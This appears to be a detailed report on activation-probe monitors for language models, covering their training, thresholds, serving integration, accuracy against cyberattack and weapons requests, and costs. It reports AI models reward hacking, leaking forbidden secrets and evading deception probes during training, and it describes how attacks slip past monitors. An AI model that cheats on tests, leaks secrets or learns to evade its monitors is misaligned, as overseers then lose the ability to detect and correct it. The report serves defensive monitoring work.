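Saving all the activations from live traffic is impractical. A trillion tokens, or about 1.4 billion requests of 700 tokens each, would produce some 670 petabytes of activations, compared with about 4 terabytes for the text itself at four bytes per token. Even saving only a few layers takes substantial storage. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 megabytes for one sequence of 8,000 tokens. A monitoring service therefore has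 to compute the scores in place and discard the activations.

This makes it harder to correct past mistakes. A company that improves its text classifier can run it over last month's stored conversations straight away. To use a new probe on them, it would have to rerun the main model over them all.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A streaming monitor has to judge each token as it arrives, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about a weapon. The same opening then gets the label "harmful" once and "harmless" once. If errors count equally at every token, the monitor does best in training by giving the opening a 50% chance of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

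Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The weight of token t is

w_t = e^(z_t / τ) / (e^(z_16 / τ) + … + e^(z_T / τ))

Here z_t is the probe's smoothed score before the sigmoid, T is the last token, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Anthropic sets τ to 1. The sum starts at token 16 because the smoothing needs 16 tokens.

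Training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses at each position. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Suppose the smoothed scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 3, so the probe rates the text as probably harmless at the first two and probably harmful at the third. The third position then gets 99.5% of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
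|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

The loss on the harmful exchange almost disappears, so training no longer pushes the probe to classify the opening as harmful. The loss on the harmless exchange nearly triples because the probe was confidently wrong at one point, which gives false alarms the heavy penalty that streaming requires.

Smoothing averages scores over 16 tokens to reduce false alarms from isolated words. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% chance of harm, while the single token alone would give over 99.9%. In Anthropic's tests on recorded attacks, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. A classifier that waits for the complete response avoids the problem with unfinished text because its label and input cover the same words.

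### Long inputs and many training runs

Google's training cost rose 22-fold with long prompts because the activations overflowed the chips' memory. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 10.8 gigabytes, so eight such prompts wouldn't fit on an 80-gigabyte chip. Kramár and colleagues loaded the data in pieces and alternated between short and long prompts to keep the mix steady throughout training. They also wrote a custom loading system that made about five times better use of the chips.

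Training with long prompts reduced the weighted test error only to 2.4%, while a better-designed probe trained on short prompts alone reached 2.5%.

The extra cost matters because developers train a probe many times. Google tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. If each design had cost 22 times as much to train, the search would have cost as much as 55,000 short training runs.

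Kramár and colleagues also trained each design from 100 different sets of random starting weights, called seeds, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, but the median improvement was only 0.3 points, and for one design the chosen seed did slightly worse. The best design beat a plain averaging probe by 3.9 points. It therefore makes sense to work on the design first, and to try many seeds only because each run takes little compute.

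### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a company needs examples of harmless traffic, and it needs more of them when it can tolerate fewer false alarms. Suppose it sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. To be 95% confident that at most a share α of other harmless requests will score higher, it needs

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

| Highest acceptable false positive rate (α) | Harmless examples needed (m) |
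|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

A large AI company can collect 6,000 harmless requests in moments, but a small firm monitoring a specialised agent may struggle to find enough. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests this kind of calculation on monitors for agents. In one setting there were only 23 harmless examples, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false positive rate. In another, 100 examples seemed enough for the 10% target, but the false positive rate on the test data was 18.7%. The calculation assumes that later traffic resembles the examples, so collecting more examples doesn't help if they differ from that traffic.

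The company also has to decide how many missed attacks it will accept in return for fewer false alarms. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they eventually used. With the lower weight, their chosen probe would have wrongly flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

### Building the probe into the serving software

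Because a probe runs inside the program that serves the model, it has to work with all the techniques that make the program fast. This is harder than reading the activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports that capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model added only 0.067% to the running time with eight requests in a batch.

To save time, serving programs record the chip's operations for one pass through the model and then replay them. The recording fixes the size and location of all the data, so a probe has to be part of the recording to run fast. The batch changes at every step as requests come and go, so the probe must track which tokens belong to which request.

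*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) extends vLLM to handle both problems. It builds probes, and tools that alter activations, into the recorded operations. Across nine such tools and four models, throughput fell by about 1.8% on average. By comparison, two popular research tools that work outside the recording made the time between tokens 2.5 and 5.4 times as long when they altered a single layer. OrigaMI can also switch a tool off in microseconds, which would be useful if a faulty probe began blocking harmless users. Restarting vLLM without the tool took 28 to 60 seconds and interrupted every request in progress.

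#### Reused prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a developer's instructions, and services avoid reprocessing it. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that vLLM divides prompts into blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses the stored keys and values for any block it has already processed. The model skips those tokens, so it produces no new activations for a probe to read.

The *Hidden states* documentation for LMCache, a caching tool, warns that activations would be missing or wrong when a later stage needs them. LMCache offers a second store that keeps activations alongside the key-value cache, but this uses additional memory.

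A monitor could store much less by saving the probe's running score at the end of each cached block and continuing from there, because a token's activations depend only on the token and the text before it. For a moving average, that means one or two numbers per block. The company would have to recompute these scores whenever it changed the probe. A suffix probe largely avoids the problem because the model always has to process the question at the end.

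#### Several machines and number formats

*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of methods for handling long texts, describes how some services process prompts on one group of machines and generate responses on another. In those services, the probe's running score has to move with the request. Large models are also split across several chips. If each chip holds different layers, a linear probe on all layers can keep a running total, so each chip passes the next one number per token instead of a whole set of activations.

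The number format and batch size can also differ between training and deployment, which slightly changes the rounding of activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* measures the effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probe classifications changed for 0.076% of prompts and 2.8% of generated texts. The changes on generated text occurred mainly because rounding had led the model to produce different words. The probes were classifying film reviews and spam, so the rates may differ for harmful content.

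Gemma 3 4B failed completely with a common 16-bit format because its activations were too large for the format, which made most of the recorded values invalid. An engineer who switched formats to save money could disable a probe this way without changing the probe itself. Compressing a model's weights is usually safer. In 840 tests on compressed models, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found no probe that became unusable.

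#### Draft models

Many services speed up generation with a small draft model that proposes several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. Schmitt-Ulms puts the speedup at two to five times. The main model computes activations for all the proposed tokens, including those it rejects, so the probe has to remove the rejected tokens' contributions from its running score.

vLLM's built-in tool for extracting activations doesn't solve this. It takes the place of the draft model and saves activations only for the prompt, which makes it more suitable for collecting training data than for monitoring live responses. The older method was to modify vLLM itself, but Schmitt-Ulms describes this as a large maintenance burden because the program's internals keep changing. Blum and colleagues' extension still requires engineers to choose by hand where to read the activations in each new model architecture.

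### Shadow running and attack testing

A shadow deployment can catch mistakes in the serving software as well as in the probe. The company can score the same texts offline and compare the verdicts one by one. Comparing only overall accuracy would hide many differences, because a new error can cancel out a correction. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, the change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

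The company then needs people to test the monitor by attacking it. Anthropic's outside testers spent 1,736 hours on its final system, about a year of full-time work for one person. A text classifier needs this testing too, and Anthropic tested the probe and classifier together, so the hours can't be divided between them.

Automated testing costs less. Kramár and colleagues at Google had a language model rewrite attacks over ten turns, with feedback after each attempt. This worked no better than ten independent first attempts, so they adopted the simpler method.

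### A new model needs a new probe

A probe's weights are fitted to one model, so even a small update to that model can make the probe unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tests how well old probes work after changes to two small open-weight models. It measures this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It counts a drop of at least 0.05 as large and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

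| Change to the model | Tests with a large drop | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the weights | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | 54% | 14% |

After model updates, probes that detect personal information had large drops in performance in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information they needed was usually still in the activations.

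A cheaper repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, learns a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This method repaired all 111 cases that needed it. It would be particularly useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, which might otherwise have to retrain a set of probes for every customer.

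The study covers only updates that keep the same architecture, so it doesn't show whether the repair would work between generations of models. Anthropic trained one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its experiments and used another on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in production. The labelled texts can be reused for a new model, and running the model over them costs little compared with serving it to customers, so most of the recurring expense is likely to be staff time spent adapting the software, checking the threshold and testing again.

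A company can keep its text classifier after updating the language model, but it still has to check that the classifier works on the new model's responses, which may be longer or more advanced.

### Why probe scores stay out of training

A company could also use a probe's score in training, rewarding the model more when the probe detects less harm. But this could teach the model to evade the probe without becoming less harmful, and the company could no longer rely on the probe as a monitor.

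*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports experiments in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. When training penalised cheating that a deception probe detected, the model sometimes stayed honest. In other cases it kept cheating and evaded the probe, either because its activations had changed or because it wrote text justifying the cheating. Activations also drifted during reinforcement learning without any penalty, so developers should recheck their probes after such training even if they never used the probes' scores in it.

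*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum essay, compares this use of probes to a test set, the data developers hold back to check a finished model. A good result means little once a developer has trained on the test set. The essay still defends research into training with internal signals. Some methods try to keep the monitor reliable; *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) tries training against several probes at once, holding some back, and training new ones afterwards.

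Goodfire uses probes as rewards but runs them on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't lower its score by changing its own activations, although it could still learn wording that the probe misses. The frozen copy also has to process everything the model in training writes, which adds computation.

Keeping the scores separate takes organisation as well as good intentions. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that developers can weaken a monitor indirectly. (The "CoT" is the model's written reasoning, which developers also use for monitoring.) For example, if developers repeatedly choose the version of a model that they catch cheating least, they may end up with one that cheats in ways that are harder to see.

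### How many people it takes

Neither Anthropic nor Google has published what its probes cost to build, but their papers name the people involved. Anthropic's paper lists three core contributors to probe development and 14 people who worked on infrastructure for probes and classifiers, with two people in both groups. Three more ran or supported the attack testing. Google's paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgments list 15 other people who helped add probes to Gemini.

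These lists suggest that putting a probe into production takes more people than designing it, but they don't show how long each person worked. Google's 15 contributors would have done 1.5 years of work in total if each spent a tenth of a year on the project, or 7.5 years if each spent half a year. Anthropic's infrastructure group also worked on the text classifiers, so only part of its time went to the probe.

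A much smaller team can build a working prototype. OrigaMI has three authors, all at the Technion in Israel, and runs on open-source software. Blum and colleagues say a production system would also need to fully isolate each monitor's memory and check that custom code is safe to run, neither of which OrigaMI does.

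## How well do probes detect what they are meant to detect?

The best probes make about as many mistakes on known kinds of misuse as a prompted language model or a small trained classifier. They are weaker on conversations that turn harmful gradually and on attacks rewritten to hide their purpose. When harmful requests are very rare, nearly all the flags from even a good probe are false, which limits what a company can do with them.

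### Requests for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with a cyberattack. For comparison, they had three language models judge the same prompts: the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash itself and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data, as it would be in production. The ordinary traffic came from a different Google product. They made some prompts about a million tokens long by surrounding a short request with code from several software projects. Other tests used conversations that begin innocently and become malicious, harmless conversations about security, and attacks altered with publicly known jailbreaks. For the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story, and a check confirmed that the story still led to a harmful answer.

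The probe designs differed most on long prompts, because each has its own way of turning many token scores into one verdict.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention-weighted average of the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
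| Highest single token for each attention head | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest weighted average over ten consecutive tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack. Taking the highest score avoids this but makes long harmless prompts more likely to be flagged. If each token had a one-in-ten-million chance of a false peak, 8.6% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would contain at least one. Averaging over ten tokens at a time smooths out most isolated peaks without diluting a short attack. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further tests, although a design that AlphaEvolve found did about equally well.

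The next table compares the chosen probe with the three language models. The first four rows give the share of harmless cases flagged, and the next five give the share of attacks missed.

| Test | Chosen probe | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
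| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 14.8% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks hidden in stories | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Weighted error on all tests | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

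The paper describes its best probes as outperforming language models in some places and comparable to them in others. These figures support "comparable", since the probe beats Flash Lite overall but comes slightly behind Flash and Pro. Applying the paper's stated weights to the nine error rates gives higher totals than the published ones, about 4.2% for the probe, 3.1% for Flash and 4.1% for Pro. Flash is still ahead. Some individual differences are tiny. For harmless security conversations, the percentages are consistent with a set of only 61, so the gap between the probe and Pro is a single conversation.

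A company would probably accept slightly more errors from a monitor that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much, but the kinds of errors also matter. The probe does well on known jailbreaks but misses about twice as many conversational attacks and hidden stories as Flash does. Its training set contained only 41 conversational attacks, which may be part of the reason.

Attackers can also try again, and if attempts were independent, someone with three different stories would get at least one past the probe 81% of the time and past Flash 50% of the time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They also tested only prompts, so the study doesn't show whether a probe would catch an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful response.

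#### Sending the uncertain cases to Flash

The cascade with the lowest error sent 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more cases to Flash raised the error because Flash changed some correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

If the probe escalates 8% of inputs to Flash, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. An appendix to the paper puts the share at about 3%, which would lower the cost to about a thirty-third. Both figures come from a test set full of attacks, so neither can be used to predict how much ordinary traffic the probe would escalate.

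The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and most of them overlap. The intervals for probes reflect how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while those for Flash reflect the limited size of the test set. Kramár and colleagues also picked the lowest-error thresholds using the test data, which tends to make the best cascade look a little better than it would on new data.

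### Recorded attempts to get weapons information

Google trained its probes on labelled examples but gave its language models only an instruction. Anthropic made a more even comparison by training both the probe and the text classifiers for the task.

The probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained on Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. None of the testers who produced these exchanges had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The team set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, so that no monitor could catch more attacks just by flagging more conversations overall.

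The setup makes all the monitors look somewhat better than they might in use. An attack counted as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point in the response, even if most of the harmful text had already been written. The team also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which avoids the very long prompts on which Google's simpler designs failed. The attacks were recorded in advance, so the attackers couldn't change tactics when a probe blocked them.

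An overall refusal rate can hide the probe's extra false alarms on harmless scientific requests. If 1% of requests are scientific, and a monitor flags 5% of those but only 0.05% of the rest, its overall rate is about 0.1%. A chemist who sends 20 scientific requests a day would still average one refusal a day.

A text classifier can correct some of the probe's mistakes because it tends to make different ones. Suppose a disguised attack scores 4 on the probe and −2 on the text classifier before the sigmoid, and that anything above 0 is a flag. With the weights in Anthropic's production system, the combined score is

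0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.3

so the system flags an attack that the text classifier alone would have missed. A harmless chemistry question that scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier gets −0.7 and goes through. In the experiment, the team chose the best weights on the same attacks it used for testing, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

### Cheating and broken rules

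A probe might be most useful when a model misbehaves without revealing it in its text. One common kind of misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test that determines its reward without doing the intended work. Goodfire reports reward hacking rates of 50% to 96% for Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so the figures cover conduct much milder than breaking into another company's systems.

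To find a signal for cheating, Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples and subtracted the average activation for honest examples from the average for cheating ones. In a made-up case, if cheating examples average (3, 1) and honest ones (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). A new activation's score is its dot product with this difference, so (2, 0) scores 4 and (0, 2) scores −2.

Goodfire then searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests. Another was about an image-conversion system that secretly stored information it would need later. Neither looks like the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a quirk of the training data. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cheating that monitors of the models' written reasoning missed, and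 that they worked well on data they weren't trained on.

In an independent study, *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared monitors in more detail, though on a much smaller model. They collected Qwen3-8B's attempts at programming problems after instructing it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". They then used AUC to measure how well each monitor ranked cheating attempts above honest ones at the same problem. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

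| Monitor | AUC | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with an instruction to look for cheating | 0.785 | 36 ms |
| Simple classifier trained on features of the finished files | 0.985 | 1 ms |
| Probe on activations from writing the code | 0.987 | 3 ms |
| The same kind of probes combined with file features | 0.997 | 8 ms |
| Probe on activations from rereading the finished files | 0.998 | 32 ms |

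The probe performs far better than the prompted monitor but about as well as a simple trained classifier that doesn't use activations, so most of its lead over the prompted monitor seems to come from training. The comparison does favour monitors that read files, because a language model labelled the attempts by examining the finished code and tests. The probe's practical advantage is that it can score work in progress. Its AUC was already 0.949 three quarters of the way through the agent's final turn.

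The choice of labels also mattered. When the agent could edit the tests, probes trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at detecting all cheating attempts, including failed ones. Training on all attempts raised the scores to at least 0.96. A company that labels only incidents that caused damage could make the same mistake.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found a similar pattern with agents that leak secrets. An operator tells an agent never to share a value such as an access token, and a second agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds. Just before each Qwen3-32B call, a probe scores how likely that call is to leak the secret. The probe reached an AUC of 0.98 on the test data, compared with 0.96 for a trained classifier that only counts words and 0.75 for a commercial monitor without task-specific training.

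The probe gives little advance warning. On the development data, its AUC was 0.96 for the call that leaks, 0.75 one call earlier and 0.53 for predicting whether the agent would ever leak.

Acting on every flag would also be disruptive. At one threshold, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent kept the secret. Because those runs had a median of 23 calls, 59% of them contained at least one false flag. With a threshold strict enough to interrupt only about 5% of those runs, the probe caught 26% of the runs that leaked.

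### What the score responds to

A probe can separate harmful examples from harmless ones in a test without detecting what makes them harmful. Raghav replayed cases in which an agent had leaked a value it was forbidden to share, but changed the rule to permit sharing. The probe's scores stayed about the same, so it was mostly detecting that the agent was about to reveal the value, whether or not the agent was allowed to.

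*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests this by keeping a scenario the same and changing only the rule that makes an action allowed or forbidden. An activation-based detector that scored 0.964 on a standard benchmark fell to 0.502 on this test, no better than chance. New probes trained on such pairs reached 0.87 to 0.89 using the same layer. The model's activations did contain information about the rule, but the original detector could score well on its benchmark without using it.

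Alarming language can cause probes to flag harmless prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes at their default, untuned threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes' lead over a classifier that uses only the words in a prompt also varied with the test set. On the dataset used for training, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best word classifier. On a dataset by different writers, the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the word classifier 0.64.

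The remedy is to train and test probes on harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, as Google did with its security questions. For an agent, this means including examples of the same action with and without permission.

### Does it have to be the working model's own activations?

A probe may succeed because activations contain information about the model that its text does not, or simply because a capable language model has processed the text. In the second case, having such a model reread the text later would work almost as well.

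In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a question whose answer isn't written in the transcript. After a user hints at an answer, a model judges whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. The monitor must determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers could check the monitor's answer because they also ran the model without the hint.

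The monitors were small add-ons that switched on after the exchange and could use everything in the model's key-value cache. One monitor used the original computations. Others were trained on the same model's computations when it processed the exchange again with changes to the wording or format.

| What the monitor could use | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
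| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same exchange after an added system instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased anecdote | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The original computations had a consistent but small advantage in AUC, at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage was larger for anecdotes where a paraphrase changed the model's answer without the hint. The exact wording matters in such borderline cases, so a monitor given a different version has less information to work with.

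Monitors trained on a replay of exactly the same tokens in the same format were almost identical to those trained on the live run. A company can therefore recreate the activations to apply a new probe to old conversations, if it has kept the exact text and the same model.

The experiment tested only the same model rereading a text. The closest evidence on using a different model is Anthropic's comparison, in which a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 read exchanges with Sonnet 4 and did slightly better than a probe on Sonnet 4. In Jiang and colleagues' study, rereading the finished files worked even better than using the activations from writing them. When the evidence of harm is visible in the text, the main advantages of using activations from the model that wrote it seem to be low cost and early warning.

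Another experiment shows why activations could still matter more for detecting deception. Oldfield, Im and colleagues added an artificial signal to a model's activations and randomly made it positive or negative. The transcript contained no clue to the sign, but an activation monitor learned to identify it, which no reader of the text could do. The experiment didn't test whether real deception leaves such a clear signal.

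### When ten exchanges in a million are harmful

Suppose 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 93% of them but also flags 5.5% of harmless exchanges. The expected numbers are

true flags: 10 × 0.93 = 9.3

false flags: 999,990 × 0.055 ≈ 55,000

About one flag in 5,900 is correct. The 5.5% false positive rate is realistic for a first stage, because Anthropic's production probe escalates about that share of traffic, and the escalation rate nearly equals the false positive rate when harm is this rare.

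The same probe would be much more convincing where the behaviour is common.

| Share of cases that are harmful | True flags per million cases | False flags per million cases | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 9 | 55,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 930 | 54,900 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 93,000 | 49,500 | 65% |
| 50% | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94% |

The rate in the last row is close to the lowest rate of reward hacking that Goodfire measured. A developer could reasonably use a signal like that to pause training runs, but not to refuse requests in a public chat service.

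Raising the threshold reduces false flags, but not by enough, and it makes the probe miss more leaks. In Raghav's test, a threshold that cut false flags from 5.5% to 0.1% of calls also cut the share of leaks caught from 82% to 21%. Even at 0.1%, a million harmless exchanges would produce 1,000 false flags. For half the flags to be correct when 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009% with no loss of detection.

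The probe's task is easier when it serves as a first stage. It clears 94.5% of the traffic, and harmful exchanges are about 17 times more common in what remains. Suppose a second monitor then catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of the original million exchanges, the system would flag about 9 harmful ones and 550 harmless ones. Most flags would still be false, but only about one exchange in 1,800 would be flagged.

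Attacks that the probe misses never reach the second monitor, so the example cascade catches only 88% of harmful exchanges. Lowering the probe's threshold until the probe catches 99% would raise the cascade's catch rate to 94%, if the second monitor stayed equally accurate, but would require more second checks. A company should therefore choose a first-stage probe mainly for how few attacks it misses at an escalation rate the company can afford.

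The second monitor also has to add new information. When Raghav stopped an agent only if the probe and a text monitor reading the same input both raised a flag, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, compared with 10 for the probe alone. He recommends escalating to something with different information, such as a person, a stronger model or a check on the agent's draft reply.

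## What does the whole bill come to for a large service?

Running the probes is one of the smallest costs of monitoring. For a service with a million exchanges a day, the engineers probably cost more than everything else combined. At a billion a day, the largest cost is either the second monitor or the people who review flagged cases, depending on how expensive the second monitor is.

### Five terms

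For a service that handles N exchanges a year, the annual cost of a cascade is

total = F + N × (c1 + f · c2 + h · c3 + r · L)

Engineering has a fixed cost F. The probe costs c1 per exchange, and a share f of exchanges goes to a second monitor at c2 each. People review a share h at c3 each. The service wrongly refuses a share r, and each wrongful refusal costs the company L in lost business.

| Term | Value used below | Where it comes from |
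|---|---|---|
| Engineering (F) | $5 million a year | Assumption |
| Probe (c1) | $185 per million exchanges | Goodfire |
| Escalation rate (f) | 5.5% | Anthropic's shadow deployment |
| Second monitor (c2) | $5,420 or $200,000 per million exchanges it reads | Goodfire |
| Human review (h and c3) | 0.01% of exchanges, $10 each | Assumptions |
| Wrongful refusals (r) | 0.05% of exchanges | Anthropic's shadow deployment, counting every refusal as wrong |
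| Loss per wrongful refusal (L) | $1 | Assumption |

The engineering budget would pay for ten people at $500,000 each, including overheads. Anthropic and Google each credit more than ten people with putting probes into production, but don't say how much time those people spent on it. Large models also require more engineering work. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the difficulty of collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, which has a more complex architecture than the small models researchers usually study.

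The $10 for a human review assumes ten minutes of work at $60 an hour. The number of cases that reach a person is harder to estimate. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks by its own agents, but not how many of those cases survive later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI wants companies to publish that number.

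A company would lose $1 per wrongful refusal if one in 240 of the refused users cancelled a $20-a-month subscription a year early. The loss could be far higher for a business customer whose product stops working.

### Are Goodfire's prices plausible?

In October 2026, Goodfire put the cost of monitoring Kimi K3 at about $185 per million exchanges with its probes, $5,420 with a cheap external monitor and $200,000 with a premium one. Goodfire sells the probes and measured these costs itself, so the figures need checking against other prices.

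The premium figure is 20 cents per exchange. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). At those prices, 20 cents would pay for reading a 20,000-token exchange and writing 4,000 tokens of reasoning about it. In the same paper, an Opus 4.7 agent looked for flaws in test questions at an average cost of about 60 cents per question. A premium monitor could therefore easily cost 20 cents per exchange, though a company could choose a cheaper one.

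The cost of the probes is most naturally compared with the cost of running Kimi K3 itself. Doubleword, a company that hosts the model, charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to its price list, *Kimi K3*. At those prices, an exchange of the average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample would cost 6.7 cents, and a million such exchanges would cost about $67,000. The probes would add 0.3% to that cost, the cheap monitor 8% and the premium monitor about 300%.

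Goodfire considers a second language model too expensive for this work. That is a fair assessment of the premium monitor, which would cost three times as much as the service itself, but it is harder to justify for the cheap monitor, since Anthropic considered an estimated 23.7% overhead acceptable for its first classifiers.

The advantage of probes is larger when measured by computation alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that they use six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models, whereas Goodfire's prices differ by a factor of 29 for the cheap monitor and 1,080 for the premium one. The $185 may include servers, software or a profit margin, but a much lower price would hardly change the total once a second monitor is used.

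Goodfire reported smaller savings from an earlier project, in which it built probes for the Japanese company Rakuten to find personal information in messages to an AI agent. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* says the probes were 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. The probes read the activations of a separate model with 8 billion parameters, so Rakuten had to pay for that model to process every message.

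### What escalation does to the saving

The $185 can't include a second check on 5.5% of exchanges, because even the cheap monitor would charge $298 for reading them. If the whole $185 went to the premium monitor, it would pay for only 925 checks per million exchanges, or 0.09%. Escalation is therefore an additional cost:

with the premium monitor: 185 + 0.055 × 200,000 = $11,185 per million

with the cheap monitor: 185 + 0.055 × 5,420 = $483 per million

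| Arrangement | Cost per million exchanges | How many times cheaper than the premium monitor on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | $185 | 1,080 |
| Probe, then cheap monitor | $483 | 414 |
| Probe, then cheap monitor, then premium monitor | $1,583 | 126 |
| Cheap monitor on everything | $5,420 | 37 |
| Probe, then premium monitor | $11,185 | 18 |
| Premium monitor on everything | $200,000 | 1 |

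Adding the premium monitor as a second stage cuts the saving from 1,080-fold to 18-fold. A cascade with the cheap monitor as its second stage costs one-eleventh as much as running that monitor on everything.

Google DeepMind, which wasn't selling probes, found a similar drop in savings when a probe escalates some cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues put the saving at over 10,000-fold for a probe alone but only about 50-fold for a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the 8% escalation rate they also report, the cascade's saving is 12-fold.

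A probe followed by the premium monitor costs twice as much as running the cheap monitor on every exchange. It would be cheaper only if the probe escalated less than 2.6% of exchanges. A company that can't get the escalation rate that low can put the cheap monitor between the probe and the premium monitor. The three-stage figure in the table assumes that the cheap monitor passes on a tenth of what it receives, so the premium monitor reads 0.55% of all exchanges. However, each stage can wrongly clear a harmful exchange.

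For its internal traffic, OpenAI adds three stages after the probes and the language model that reviews their flags: an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

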